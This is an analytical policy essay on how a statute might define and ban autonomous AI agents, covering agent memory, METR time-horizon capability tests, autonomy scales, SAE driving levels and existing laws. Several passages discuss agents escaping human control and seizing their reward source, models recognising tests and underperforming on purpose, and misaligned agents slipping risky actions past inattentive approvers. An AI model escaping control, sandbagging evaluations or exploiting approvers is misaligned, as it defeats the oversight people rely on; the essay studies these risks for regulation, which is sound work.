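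OpenClaw, a program for running a personal AI agent, stores the agent's memory in plain text files and, according to its documentation, has "no hidden state". A long-term file holds facts and decisions, an optional file holds the user's preferences, and others hold daily notes. By default, a background process moves useful notes into the long-term file. An inspector could require the owner to turn this process off, but the agent could still write notes and read them back.

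An agent that reads on Tuesday what it planned on Monday can carry on with the plan. In court, the prosecutor would point out that the long-term file is called MEMORY.md, and the defence would reply that it is an ordinary text file and that the model itself never changes. Osmond and Jego would support the defence on the mechanism. They correctly stress that such "memory" is only stored text that the scaffold puts back into the model's input, but this has little bearing on the purpose of the rule. Anthropic recommends this method for long software projects. The first session sets up a progress log and a list of features, and each later session reads them before continuing, so wiping the conversation every night would barely interrupt the work.

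The statute might exempt ordinary files and ban only purpose-built memory systems, which extract facts from past conversations and store them for later retrieval. *MemoryTax* (Peng, 2026) provides some evidence that this distinction is losing its technical basis. Peng tested several methods on 152 questions about one long conversation. With GPT-4o-mini, an old and weak model, the purpose-built system Mem0 answered 78% correctly, against 63% for Pi, a coding agent that searched the raw conversation in a single file. With Claude Opus 5.5, Pi scored 99% and Mem0 95%. Much of Pi's lead came from photo captions that Mem0 did not receive, and on the 88 questions that did not depend on photos, Pi scored 100% and Mem0 99%. The study covers one conversation, with one run per combination of method and model, so the small differences mean little, but the ordinary file clearly did not handicap the strong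 model. Anthropic likewise reports in *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* that memory works best when it builds on tools that agents already use, and its system stores memories as files.

The drafter could instead list every kind of storage. *IFCMemoryBench* (2026) distinguishes databases searched by similarity of meaning, graphs of linked facts, and plain text files. *MemMachine* (2026) describes a system that can keep memory as text and also in the model's cached internal state or its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. A statute that covered all of these would catch any AI system that saves a document and can open it again.

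A definition based on how an agent is built would still miss some forms of memory. *Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary* (2026) reports experiments in which an agent's surroundings served as its memory without anyone intending it. For example, an agent inviting people to a conference doesn't need to keep notes on whom it has invited if it can read the sent-mail folder.

A more workable rule would prescribe where the system runs instead of using the word "memory". Peng ran each question for the coding agents in a fresh container that held only the conversation and could connect only to the model. A law could require such a container for each job, forbid any connection to outside storage and have the operator destroy the container afterwards. An inspector could check all of this in the configuration. A translation service could easily comply once it had returned its text, but a coding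 assistant could not, because the program it saves for its user also records its progress.

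## Defining a prohibited agent by what it is able to do

A statute that defines prohibited agents by capability would ban any system that tests show could act as a dangerous agent, regardless of how it was built or whether anyone has used it that way. American firearms law similarly treats a weapon that no longer fires automatically as a machine gun if someone could readily restore that ability. An inspector could act before a system does harm, and would not have to consider whether its memory sits in a database or a text file. But the law would need a test of capability that stands up in court.

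### Long-term planning agents

*Regulating Advanced Artificial Agents*, published in *Science* in 2024 by the computer scientist Michael Cohen with Noam Kolt, Yoshua Bengio, Gillian Hadfield and Stuart Russell, makes a proposal of this kind for "long-term planning agents" (LTPAs). These are algorithms designed to produce plans and to prefer those they expect to serve a given goal better over a long period. A summary by CHAI (2024), Cohen's research centre at Berkeley, quotes the core rule: "Developers should not be permitted to build sufficiently capable LTPAs". The proposal would also strictly control the resources needed to build them.

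The rule prohibits a program only if it is both designed to plan over a long horizon and capable of escaping human control. It does not cover a program that plans one day's deliveries for a van, because that planning horizon is short. A program that plans ten years ahead is a long-term planning agent, but it is still legal if it is too weak to escape human control.

Cohen explained the concern behind the rule in a 2024 interview with the American Center for AI Policy. He argued that a very advanced agent trained by reinforcement learning would be good at getting high scores, or "reward", and that the surest way to keep getting reward is to take over its source and stop anyone from interfering. Cohen grants that some long-term planners would be harmless, but says nobody knows how to build one that could escape human control but would not.

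Testing can't establish whether a particular agent would decline a chance to escape. A tester who offers a real chance may lose control of the agent, and a fake one, offered in a sealed simulation, works only until an agent recognises it and behaves well in order to be released. Cohen points out that such tests might work for years on every existing agent and still be irrelevant to the first one that recognises them as tests.

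Cohen would therefore have regulators ask whether an agent *could* escape. They would list the capabilities that make escape possible, then estimate how much computation and what kind of training it takes to produce them. Nobody would be allowed to train a long-term planner with more computation than that. Cohen calls computation a crude proxy and leaves the limit open, suggesting 10 to a power in the twenties or perhaps the thirties. In *AI agents should be regulated based on autonomous action sequences*, Osogami (2025) objects that limits on training computation miss the capability an agent gains while running, by using more computation to work out what to do. Testing the finished system would capture those gains.

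### Measuring capability in hours

The best-developed candidate for such a test is the 50% time horizon, which Kwa, West and colleagues at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). It is the length of task, measured by how long skilled people take, that an AI completes with a 50% success rate.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR collects tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity whose results a program can check. It pays professionals with about five years' experience to do most of them as quickly as they can, and uses the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts as the task's length. A model in a scaffold then makes six attempts at each task, and reviewers look for cheating. METR fits a curve showing how the chance of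 success falls as tasks get longer, and finds the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

The result measures the difficulty of the tasks an AI can complete, not how long it works or how far ahead it plans. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, and a model can finish a week's worth of programming in an afternoon without choosing any step for its effects next year. A high score shows that a system can get through a long series of steps that depend on one another, which an escape would presumably require, but not that it is a long-term planner in Cohen's sense.

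METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives the formula for the curve:

task length at success rate *p* = *h* × (1/*p* − 1)<sup>1/β</sup>

Here *h* is the 50% time horizon and β describes how sharply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) gives GPT-5, OpenAI's main model of 2025, a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% but only 25 minutes at 80%, which implies a β of about 0.8. On that curve, GPT-5 would complete an eight-hour task about a quarter of the time, and its 10% horizon would be roughly 34 hours.

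So a statute has to specify a success rate as well as a number of hours. The 80% figure suits an employer, who wants high reliability, but there is reason to use a low rate in a law against disasters, since an agent that breaks out of its container in one attempt out of ten is dangerous if it can keep trying. However, GPT-5's 34-hour figure is extrapolated well beyond most of the tasks METR had. Retrying also helps less than the percentages suggest. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third and always failed at another third, so repeated attempts would change the outcome only for the rest.

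### An eight-hour limit

Suppose the law forbids any system with a 50% time horizon above eight hours. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) estimates the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at 5 hours 20 minutes, with an error range from 2 hours 50 minutes to just over 12 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports an estimate of about 12 hours for its successor, Claude Opus 4.6, with a range from 5.3 to 66 hours. Based on the best estimates, the law would allow Opus 4.5 but forbid Opus 4.6.

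Both models' ranges include the eight-hour limit, so a court's decision would depend on who has the burden of proof. Both models are legal if the prosecutor must show that a model is over the limit, and illegal if the developer must show that it is under. Moving the limit by an hour or two would not change either result.

Corrections to the method can also change whether a model is legal. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* records that METR found a mistake in its curve-fitting in March 2026, and that Opus 4.6's time horizon fell from about 14.5 hours to 12 as a result. Under a 14-hour limit, the model would have been illegal in February and legal in March. In January, METR had revised its set of tasks, which raised GPT-5's horizon by 55%, to 3 hours 34 minutes.

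### What moves the number

METR's comparison of test software suggests that switching between competent scaffolds has a modest effect. On the same tasks, the result for OpenAI's o3 fell from 94 minutes to 78 and the result for Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 122 to 164, changes well within the error ranges. But both scaffolds were serious attempts to get good work out of a model. A regulator who used a poor scaffold would understate what a buyer with a better one could do.

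Restricting how a model reasons makes much more difference. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* roughly estimates that a recent OpenAI model can finish tasks that take a person 15 to 40 minutes when it must answer without first writing out its reasoning (its "chain of thought", or CoT). The outer range is 8 minutes to an hour. Under normal conditions, the same model can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, as Faisal (2026) reported in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*. The two figures come from different sets of tasks, so only the rough size of the gap is meaningful.

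The mix of tasks matters just as much. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by looking at the screen than for software tasks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares benchmark-based estimates with data from inside AI companies. At 80% success, the estimates were 33 times as long as the horizon OpenAI found in its own work, and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam converted scores on other benchmarks into hours, so the exact ratios are uncertain. Still, Hong (2026) reached a similar view of real work in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, which tested six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI and found that none met its standard for an employee.

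A defence lawyer would cite the results on office work and a prosecutor would cite those on well-defined programming problems, but neither set of tasks quite suits this law. An agent that fails to write a usable report for Epoch may still be able to break into a server, so a regulator following Cohen would do better to test the particular skills an escape requires.

The human times used to calculate the horizons are also uncertain. METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks in its January set that take eight hours or more, and relied on estimates for the others. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, calculated that a systematic error in the human times could move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A nominal eight-hour limit might then mean anywhere from 3.5 to 18 hours. METR also ignores people's failed attempts, and counting them would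 raise the horizons by 28% to 47%.

Task length is an uneven measure of difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AIs and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A legislature that raised its limit from 3 minutes to 30 would allow very little additional capability.

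### When models outrun the tasks

A test cannot rank models that pass nearly all of it. Cotra, who works at METR, says the range for Opus 4.6 was huge because few of the tasks were very long, and people had often guessed how long those would take. In May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, which reached at least 16 hours, and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. A law with a 40-hour limit would have been unenforceable that month, since no available test could show that anyone had crossed it.

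Small task sets are also easy to game. *How to game the METR plot* points out that only 14 tasks fell in the one-to-four-hour range, where the leading models of 2025 scored, and that their topics were public. A company could train on those topics and raise its score, perhaps without meaning to. Under a prohibition, a developer would instead benefit from a model that did badly on only those 14 tasks. The regulator would have to keep its tasks secret and replace them often.

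In November 2026, METR published an update to its test, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that measurement is becoming more difficult. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added much longer tasks and some that require judgement. In one task, models designed new tests for AI, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful.

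Faisal reports that horizons on the updated test double every 3.6 months. At that rate they grow about a hundredfold in two years, which would raise GPT-6 Astra's horizon from a work week to roughly two working years. By the time a regulator had timed people on tasks that long, several more generations of models would have come out.

### One model, two uses

A legal line based on what a model can do may outlaw services along with agents. OpenAI already uses a capability line internally, and its *Safety overview* (2026) describes GPT-6 Astra as the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI released it widely anyway, with stronger protections against harmful use. People who defend computer systems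 need to find the same flaws, and most customers want the model for other purposes. If the law had prohibited models at the "Critical" level, it would have banned every tutor and translation page running on GPT-6 Astra.

The regulator could test each system as sold. A translation page with no tools would then pass, whatever model it uses. But that result would be little evidence of what the model could do if a customer with direct access wrote a short loop to run it as an agent, or if somebody stole it. The regulator could account for those dangers by testing the model in the best scaffold available, but it would then also ban the translation page if the page's model could act as a prohibited agent in that scaffold.

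Cohen proposes exempting some systems because of their design. A system that only imitates people would be exempt, however capable, because Cohen expects it to do roughly what a person would. Cohen has also designed an agent that works inside a sealed room and gets reward only for what happens before the door opens, so it has no reason to plan for anything later.

The exemption for imitators probably covers fewer products than it did in 2024. Cohen said then that chatbots were technically reinforcement learners but got their ability from imitating human text. Reinforcement learning has since driven much of the progress in coding and mathematics, so many popular products no longer count as pure imitators. Cohen accepts that the ban would catch some harmless systems but argues that waiting for a tighter boundary would be too dangerous. That may be right if the danger is human extinction, but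 a company whose product translates letters would find it hard to accept.

### Models that recognise a test

Cohen's objection to testing concerned how an agent would behave if it had a chance to escape. Capability tests have a related weakness, because a model may recognise the test and do badly on purpose. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes how the organisation checked GPT-5 for this. An AI reviewer read the model's written reasoning, and OpenAI answered a checklist of questions about whether the results could be misleading. METR concluded that deliberate underperformance was unlikely, although the review also found many cases of cheating. The check works only if a model's written reasoning reflects what it is doing.

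Models can still recognize when they are being tested. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document released with the model, lists this among the limits on the company's findings and warns that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability in other settings. Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (November 2026) quotes the card for the next model, GPT-6.2 Astra, as reporting more signs that the model knew when it was being evaluated.

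Models often refuse dangerous requests, which makes them look less capable than they are, but this is easy to correct for. *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next* reports that OpenAI counts such refusals as successes, which gives a cautious upper estimate of capability. A statute could require the same. This correction would not work when a model appears to try but gets the answer wrong, because that looks just like inability.

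A high score on a capability test is better evidence of what a model can do than a low score is of what it cannot. Solving a 40-hour problem without cheating demonstrates the ability to do so, while a model that fails may be weak, badly set up or deliberately underperforming. Capability tests are therefore a safer basis for prohibiting a system than for certifying it as harmless. This is one reason to keep a limit on computation as well, because underperforming on a test cannot hide from an auditor how much computation was used to train the model.

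### Acting before the harm

Despite these problems, a capability line can stop a system before it has copied itself anywhere, which a conduct rule cannot do. It therefore does not depend on deterring an owner who may not have intended the harm. This is a very strong argument for a capability line where nobody could reverse a loss of control.

But testing a finished model is rather late, because by then a thief can steal it and its developer may have been using it internally for weeks. "Regulating advanced artificial agents," by Cohen et al. in *Science*, proposes a ban on building dangerous agents, so regulators would have to predict capability before training starts.

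METR tried a version of this in its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It projected the trend in time horizons six months ahead and asked whether models at that level could cause the disasters it was worried about. The trend is a firmer basis for law than any single score. ErnestScribbler found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis, even though the horizons themselves changed a great deal. A regulator can use the measure to estimate when models will approach a line, even where it can't prove that a particular model has crossed it.

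A legislature could build that forecast into the limit. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, they roughly triple in six, so a government that wanted six months' warning before models reached 100 hours would set its limit at about 32 hours. The law would then also ban some useful, harmless models with horizons between 32 and 100 hours. The 100-hour figure is invented, because nobody has established how long a time horizon an agent would need to escape.

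## Autonomy levels as a legal threshold

An autonomy level is a numbered step on a scale of how much a system does without a person. A legislature can turn such a scale into law by defining the levels, having someone assign each system a level, and attaching legal consequences to those above a cut-off. It might require a licence for Level 4 and ban Level 5. Mitchell and colleagues draw their line at the top of a five-level scale. Osmond and Jego would reject any such scale because they hold that agency does not come in degrees.

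Since inspectors have no agreed way to measure autonomy, a great deal depends on who assigns the level and what evidence they use.

### Five roles for the user

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define autonomy as the extent to which developers have designed an agent to operate without its user's involvement. Their levels describe the role left to the user. They illustrate all five with the same request, for a report on how generative AI has affected the American economy:

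1. Operator. The user plans the research and does most of it, while the agent suggests search terms and summarises articles on request.
2. Collaborator. The user and the agent divide up the work, and the user can edit the agent's share or take it over at any time.
3. Consultant. The agent plans and does most of the work but asks which topics to explore further. The user can request changes but may have no way to take over.
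4. Approver. The agent contacts the user only when it gets stuck, needs a password or is about to do something consequential.
5. Observer. The agent does everything. The user can read its logs and press an emergency off switch, but has no other control.

The model, the tools and the computer stay the same throughout. Feng and colleagues use this to argue that autonomy is a design choice developers can make separately from capability. A very capable agent can ask permission before every step, and a weak one can run alone on an easy job. Like Safin and Balta, they also distinguish autonomy from what a system can affect.

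If autonomy is a design choice, a developer could comply with a ban on Level 5 by making the agent stop and ask the user questions, and still use a capable model. The translation page that a capability limit would outlaw could stay on sale. But a customer who finds the questions annoying may be able to switch them off as easily as the developer added them.

Feng and colleagues propose "autonomy certificates" to keep track of such choices. A certificate would state the highest level at which an agent may operate with a particular model, set of tools and environment. To get one, the developer would give an outside body a working copy of the agent and an "autonomy case", a written argument, with evidence, that the agent behaves at a certain level and no higher. The outside body could be a government institute, a nonprofit or a company, and it would run its own private tests before issuing the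 certificate. If the developer then added a tool that can alter a database, the certificate would lapse until renewed. Feng and colleagues do not propose banning any level, and they think Level 5 may be justified in a sealed environment or where human intervention makes the results worse.

The proposed test for assigning levels is less convincing than the certificate. The agent first attempts a set of tasks alone, and if it reaches a chosen success rate, it is Level 5. Otherwise a standby user offers approvals, then advice, then closer collaboration until it succeeds, and the least help it needs determines its level. The level therefore depends partly on capability. Suppose two agents never ask for permission, and one is competent while the other is clumsy. The competent agent gets Level 5 and the clumsy one gets a lower level, although nobody supervises the clumsy one any more closely and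 it may well do more damage. A developer could also lower an agent's level by persuading the tester to use harder tasks. A legal test would do better to record when an agent stops for permission, including on tasks it could have finished without permission.

### One system on three scales

*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) replaces the single level with a profile of four scores, each from 0 to 5, for autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality. Efficacy depends on how strongly a system can affect its environment and on whether that environment is simulated, physical or "mediated", meaning that the system acts on the world through people. Complete control of a simulation and slight control over physical objects both score 3.

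In their September 2026 survey, Lassiter and Bent group other people's measures under the survey's five dimensions and set several rival autonomy scales side by side, but they offer no score of their own. One of the scales, from the OECD, has four steps, from systems that only make recommendations to systems that act with no human involvement. Lassiter and Bent also list the human intervention rate, which is the share of tasks in which a supervisor has to approve, undo or correct something.

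A lettings agency might use a system to handle repairs. The system reads tenants' messages, finds a plumber, books the visit and pays the bill. The manager can cancel any booking from a dashboard but never does. The manager must also approve any repair above £500, which covers 12 of the 200 repairs in a month. The agency then raises the limit to £5,000, and only one repair a month needs approval.

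| Measure of autonomy | Approval above £500 | Approval above £5,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues | Level 4 | Level 4 |
| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel | 3 or 4 | 3 or 4 |
| OECD scale, in Lassiter and Bent | Low for 12 repairs, medium for 188 | Low for 1 repair, medium for 199 |
| Intervention rate, in Lassiter and Bent | 6% | 0.5% |

The agency has removed eleven of its twelve monthly approvals, but the system's level on the first two scales has not changed. On Feng and colleagues' scale, the manager is an approver both before and after the change. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's wording is ambiguous in both cases. A level 3 system relies on a person for "critical determinations", while a level 4 system does everything alone in certain circumstances and has oversight outside them. Approving an expensive boiler fits either description, so the agency would not know whether a ban starting at level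 4 covered its system.

The rest of the profile is also hard to score. The system probably scores 3 for goal complexity, because it breaks a repair into smaller jobs, and 2 for generality. Its efficacy is 3 if the plumber counts as a human intermediary. But the payment does not fit any of the three environments well, because it leaves the bank without any person interpreting it and moves nothing physical. This gap is a problem for scoring AI agents, which do much of their work by sending commands to other computers.

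Only the last two measures reflect the change. The OECD scale does so by assigning different levels to different repairs, so the system as a whole has no single level. The intervention rate is the most informative, but an inspector cannot calculate it before release because it requires logs of the system in use.

### Who is watching the road

Carmakers and regulators have worked with an autonomy scale for about a decade. *J3016 201806* (2018), an edition of the standard from the engineering body SAE International, defines six levels. At Level 0 the driver does all the driving. A Level 1 feature controls either steering or speed, and a Level 2 feature controls both while the driver supervises. A Level 3 feature does all the driving in certain conditions, but a person must be ready to take over on request. At Level 4 the car can bring itself to safety if nobody takes over, but it works only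 within limits, such as a particular city or kind of road. Level 5 has no such limits.

SAE International separates Level 2 from Level 3 by whether the driver must supervise the feature during normal operation. A feature is Level 2 if its maker expects the driver to watch the road, and Level 3 if the driver may read a book until an alarm sounds. Two cars could therefore take the same bend equally well and be classified at different levels.

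SAE International describes its driving automation levels as "assigned, rather than measured". They reflect the maker's design intent, and SAE considered it impracticable to specify a complete set of tests to verify them. A Level 5 car therefore remains Level 5 when it meets a road it cannot handle, and a Level 3 user who falls asleep is still supposed to take over. ISO/SAE International's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021), the later joint edition, likewise still treats a driver who stops watching the road as the driver.

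This is sensible for the standard's purpose, which is to make clear who should do what. Drivers need to know before they set off whether they may look away, and they could not learn that from a label that changed with the car's performance. SAE International also states that the standard imposes no requirements. The approach becomes a problem when a law attaches duties to the label, because the maker chooses it.

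### Tesla's Level 2 car

Mobility Engineering Technology's *U.S. DoT Chooses SAE J3016 for Vehicle-Autonomy Policy Guidance* describes the 2016 U.S. federal guidance, which made manufacturers responsible for determining their own systems' automation levels. The federal road-safety agency would review each designation and advise the manufacturer if it disagreed. Some states defined an autonomous vehicle as roughly Level 3 or above, so a manufacturer that declared Level 2 stayed outside those states' rules for autonomous vehicles.

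Tesla's driver-assistance product, now called Full Self-Driving (Supervised) in the US, is Level 2, but from May 2021 the company advertised it as designed to make trips with "no action required by the person in the driver's seat". California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) accused Tesla of false advertising, and an administrative judge agreed after a five-day hearing in July 2025, according to the DMV's *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025). Electrek's *Tesla avoids 30 day California sales suspension after dropping misleading Autopilot marketing* (2026) quotes the judge's finding that the name "Autopilot" followed "a long but unlawful tradition of intentionally using ambiguity to mislead consumers".

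The judge proposed suspending Tesla's manufacturing and dealer licences for 30 days. In December 2025 the DMV adopted the findings but softened the penalty, giving Tesla 60 days to address its use of the name "Autopilot". In February the California DMV announced in *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026) that the company had stopped using the name in its California marketing and would keep its licences. Konnath (2026) reported in *Tesla Says Calif. DMV 'Baselessly' Called It A False Advertiser* that Tesla then asked a Los Angeles court to vacate the order.

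The DMV's case concerned marketing, not whether Level 2 was the right label. SAE International holds that a feature intended for Level 4 does not become Level 2 just because a test driver supervises it. Tesla's 2021 advertisement reads like a statement of Level 4 intent, while the DMV's position was that the cars could not operate as autonomous vehicles at all. A scale based on intent does not clearly classify a feature when the company describes its intentions differently to customers and to regulators.

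European governments check driver-assistance systems before sale. The Dutch regulator approved Tesla's system in April 2026 after an eighteen-month assessment, and five more countries had accepted the Dutch certificate by September, according to Popa (*Lawmaker demands federal action after 43 Tesla drivers were filmed asleep*, 2026). Germany's transport ministry objected to the name "Full Self-Driving" because the driver must pay attention at all times. Tesla now sells the system in Europe as "Tesla Assisted Driving", but Lambert (*Tesla drops 'Full Self-Driving' name in Europe after Germany pushback*, 2026) found that little else in the sales pitch had changed. Italy approved the system in November, and Chen (*Tesla’s assisted driving system gets the green light for rollout in Italy*, 2026) reported that an EU vote was due before the end of the year.

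A more accurate name for the system does not keep drivers attentive. Some owners use it for 95% of their trips (TechSpot, *Some Tesla owners are using Full Self-Driving for 95% of their trips*, 2026), and Popa describes an NBC News investigation that found 43 videos of owners asleep or otherwise distracted at the wheel. The car has a camera that checks whether the driver is watching, but owners defeat it with sunglasses, doll heads and photographs of themselves. The car remains at Level 2 on the SAE scale even when the camera has been defeated.

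### A legal test and an authorisation

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 uses a "self-driving test" instead of the SAE levels. To pass, a vehicle must have a feature that its maker intends to let it travel autonomously, and it must also be capable of doing so safely and legally. "Autonomously" means that equipment controls the vehicle and that no individual is monitoring it or its surroundings with a view to immediate intervention.

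A vehicle that could pass also needs authorisation from the government, which judges it against published safety principles. These principles must aim for authorised vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. A company then takes responsibility for how the authorised vehicle drives, and the person in the driving seat gets immunity from many driving offences while the self-driving feature is on. The Act also makes it an offence to market a vehicle in a way likely to confuse people about whether it can drive itself. The government aims to implement the Act fully in the second half of 2027, so courts have not yet tested it.

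This approach would be difficult to copy in a ban on autonomous AI agents, because developers would not have the same incentives as carmakers. A carmaker wants to pass the British test and will supply evidence to do so, since authorisation lets it sell a car that the owner need not watch. Under a prohibition, a developer would want to fail the test and would collect evidence that somebody supervises its agent. The British approach would work better in a licensing law, which would require a developer to prove an unsupervised agent safe before selling it.

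### What one number hides

SAE International acknowledges that its levels combine two separate questions: how the person and the system share the driving, and the conditions in which they do so. Driverless airport shuttles on closed tracks have operated at Level 4 for decades. A Level 3 car that handles open roads, mixed traffic and bad weather is a far greater technical achievement, despite its lower number. The levels therefore do not rank systems by merit or sophistication, and a legal cut-off that used them to rank danger would restrict the shuttle before the car.

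A legal threshold based on autonomy alone can fail to separate narrow AI systems from general ones. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel give AlphaGo, a program that only plays the board game Go, an autonomy score of 3. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 language model, gets the same score when it has tools, although it can operate a computer and work in many fields. Waymo's driverless taxi gets 4. A ban on systems with autonomy scores of 4 and above would prohibit the taxi and permit the other two.

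A law could state the conditions along with the autonomy level, as SAE International recommends for cars, or add a second scale for what the system can change, like Safin and Balta's. But either change gives developers a second way to avoid the ban and leaves the autonomy score as easy to manipulate as before.

### Approvers who never refuse

The easiest way to manipulate that score is to add a nominal approver, a person whose consent the system requires but who never really considers the request. Suppose a clerk has to approve 600 payments in an eight-hour day, which allows 48 seconds for each with no breaks. If the clerk approves them all without reading any, the system is Level 4 on Feng and colleagues' scale but behaves like Level 5.

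Feng and colleagues note that a Level 4 agent that needs only a simple approval to start earning money is about as risky as a Level 5 agent that earns money unaided. They also worry that a misaligned agent, whose aims conflict with its user's, could exploit a bored approver to get risky actions through. But their definitions make evasion easier because a "user" may be another AI system. Under a literal reading, a developer could move an agent from Level 5 to Level 4 by adding a second program that always approves its requests.

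A statute could require a human approver, but the Tesla drivers who fell asleep suggest that this would not achieve much by itself. They fell asleep even though a camera was watching them and their lives were at stake. A clerk who approves invoices under neither pressure will probably pay less attention.

An inspector cannot identify a nominal approver from the refusal rate alone, since a clerk who never refuses may have a very reliable system. The inspector could learn more by inserting faulty requests and seeing whether the clerk catches them, as airports do when they project fake weapons onto X-ray screens to test their staff. A law could make this test a condition of Level 4. The classification would then depend on how a particular customer's staff behave, so the developer could not determine it in advance.

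### Sorting duties instead of banning

A scale too imprecise for a ban can still help a regulator decide what to require of whom. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel suggest that an agent restricted to a single automated task might need only periodic review, while a highly autonomous one might need continuous monitoring and a way for people to override it. Under their other scores, an agent that acts on the physical world would need an impact assessment, and one with complex goals would need more than a comparison of its outputs with its instructions. Feng and colleagues would have testers examine long-term planning in agents at Levels 4 and 5, and the parts that decide when to consult the user in agents at Levels 2 and 3.

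Mistakes do less harm under such a system. If an assessor wrongly puts the lettings agency at Level 4 instead of Level 3, the agency pays for some monitoring it did not need, whereas under a ban it would lose the product. Developers also gain less from evasion. A developer that adds a nominal approver to move an agent from Level 5 to Level 4 avoids a few requirements, while under a ban the same move could save its whole business.

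Duties still give makers a reason to understate the level. Tesla classified its system as Level 2 when some states' rules for autonomous vehicles began at Level 3, so a single level made a large difference even though Tesla faced no ban. A legislature that uses levels should keep the increase in duties from each level to the next small and have someone other than the maker assign the levels. It should also apply the Level 5 duties to any Level 4 agent whose developer cannot show that the approvals are real.

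## How existing laws and bills word the definition

Legislators have been defining automated agents since at least 2000. Most of the resulting laws regulate agents, but several recent American bills would prohibit some kinds of AI.

Two simple products that few supporters of a ban on autonomous agents have in mind help show how far each wording reaches. The first is a script, a short program that a shop's computer runs at 2 a.m. every day. It sends the day's complaints to a language model, which drafts replies, and then emails those replies to the customers before anyone has read them. The second is a chatbot with no tools or memory that answers one question and stops.

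### Contracts made by machines

The E-SIGN Act, the US federal law on electronic signatures, has been in force since 2000. Its definition of an "electronic agent", as quoted by the law firm Baker McKenzie, covers any computer program "used independently to initiate an action" or to respond to electronic records "without review or action by an individual at the time". The definition depends on whether a person reviewed the action when it happened, not on the program's goals, planning or intelligence. Baker McKenzie considers the wording broad enough to cover modern AI agents, but it also covers the order page of an online bookshop from 2001.

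The nightly script is an electronic agent under this definition, and would be one even without the language model. The chatbot probably is too, since a typed question is an electronic record and nobody reviews the answer. This breadth does little harm because the Act attaches few legal consequences to the term. A court may not refuse to enforce a contract solely because an electronic agent helped to make it, as long as the agent's action is legally attributable to the person who would be bound. If the script promises a customer a refund, the shop can't escape the promise solely because no human wrote the email, but the court still has to decide whether the script's action is legally attributable to the shop.

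A 2025 California law, as described by Baker McKenzie, bars a company that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in its defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The company can still dispute what caused the harm, whether anyone could have foreseen it and how much of the fault was its own. The legislature did not need to separate services from agents, because the bar applies to both.

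### Regulating agents without defining them

The EU's AI Act, in force since 2024 with duties phased in, does not define an agent. Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) say in *AI Agents Under EU Law* that legislators deliberately left out a definition to avoid updating it whenever designs changed. The Act instead defines an AI system as a machine-based system that operates with "varying levels of autonomy" and infers from its inputs how to produce outputs such as content or decisions.

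"Varying" sets no clear minimum level of autonomy, so the autonomy clause excludes very little. The word "infers" excludes more, including scripts that only follow rules their programmers wrote. But such a script becomes part of an AI system when it calls a language model, so the definition covers both test products.

The legal duties attached to an AI system depend mainly on what people use it for. Nannini and colleagues say that what matters is the field a system works in, the outside actions it takes and whose rights those actions affect. A system that ranks job applicants is high-risk and needs risk management, logs and human oversight, while a coding agent is mostly subject to transparency duties. A chatbot that scores one CV at a time could therefore face heavier duties than an agent that writes software unattended for a week. This makes sense for preventing unfair hiring, but a law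 meant to prevent loss of control over AI would put the heavier duties on the agent.

As of early 2026, the European Commission's AI Office had published no guidance specifically on agents. Nannini and colleagues nevertheless conclude that a high-risk agent cannot currently meet the Act's requirements if its behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace. The requirements therefore amount to a ban on such agents, without the need to define a prohibited class.

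### Dividing up the decisions

China's government defines agents in Implementation Opinions that three of its bodies, including the internet regulator, issued on 8 May 2026. Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026) gives the definition as intelligent systems capable of "autonomous perception, memory, decision-making, interaction, and execution". If a system needs all five capabilities, the chatbot is not an agent because it remembers and executes nothing. The script probably isn't one either, but it would come closer if the shop added a file recording which customers the script had already answered.

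The answer matters little because the Opinions are policy guidance that regulators will have to turn into detailed rules, and much of the text promotes agents, with 19 suggested areas of use. Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* describes the approach as "deploy first, govern along the way" and includes a full translation.

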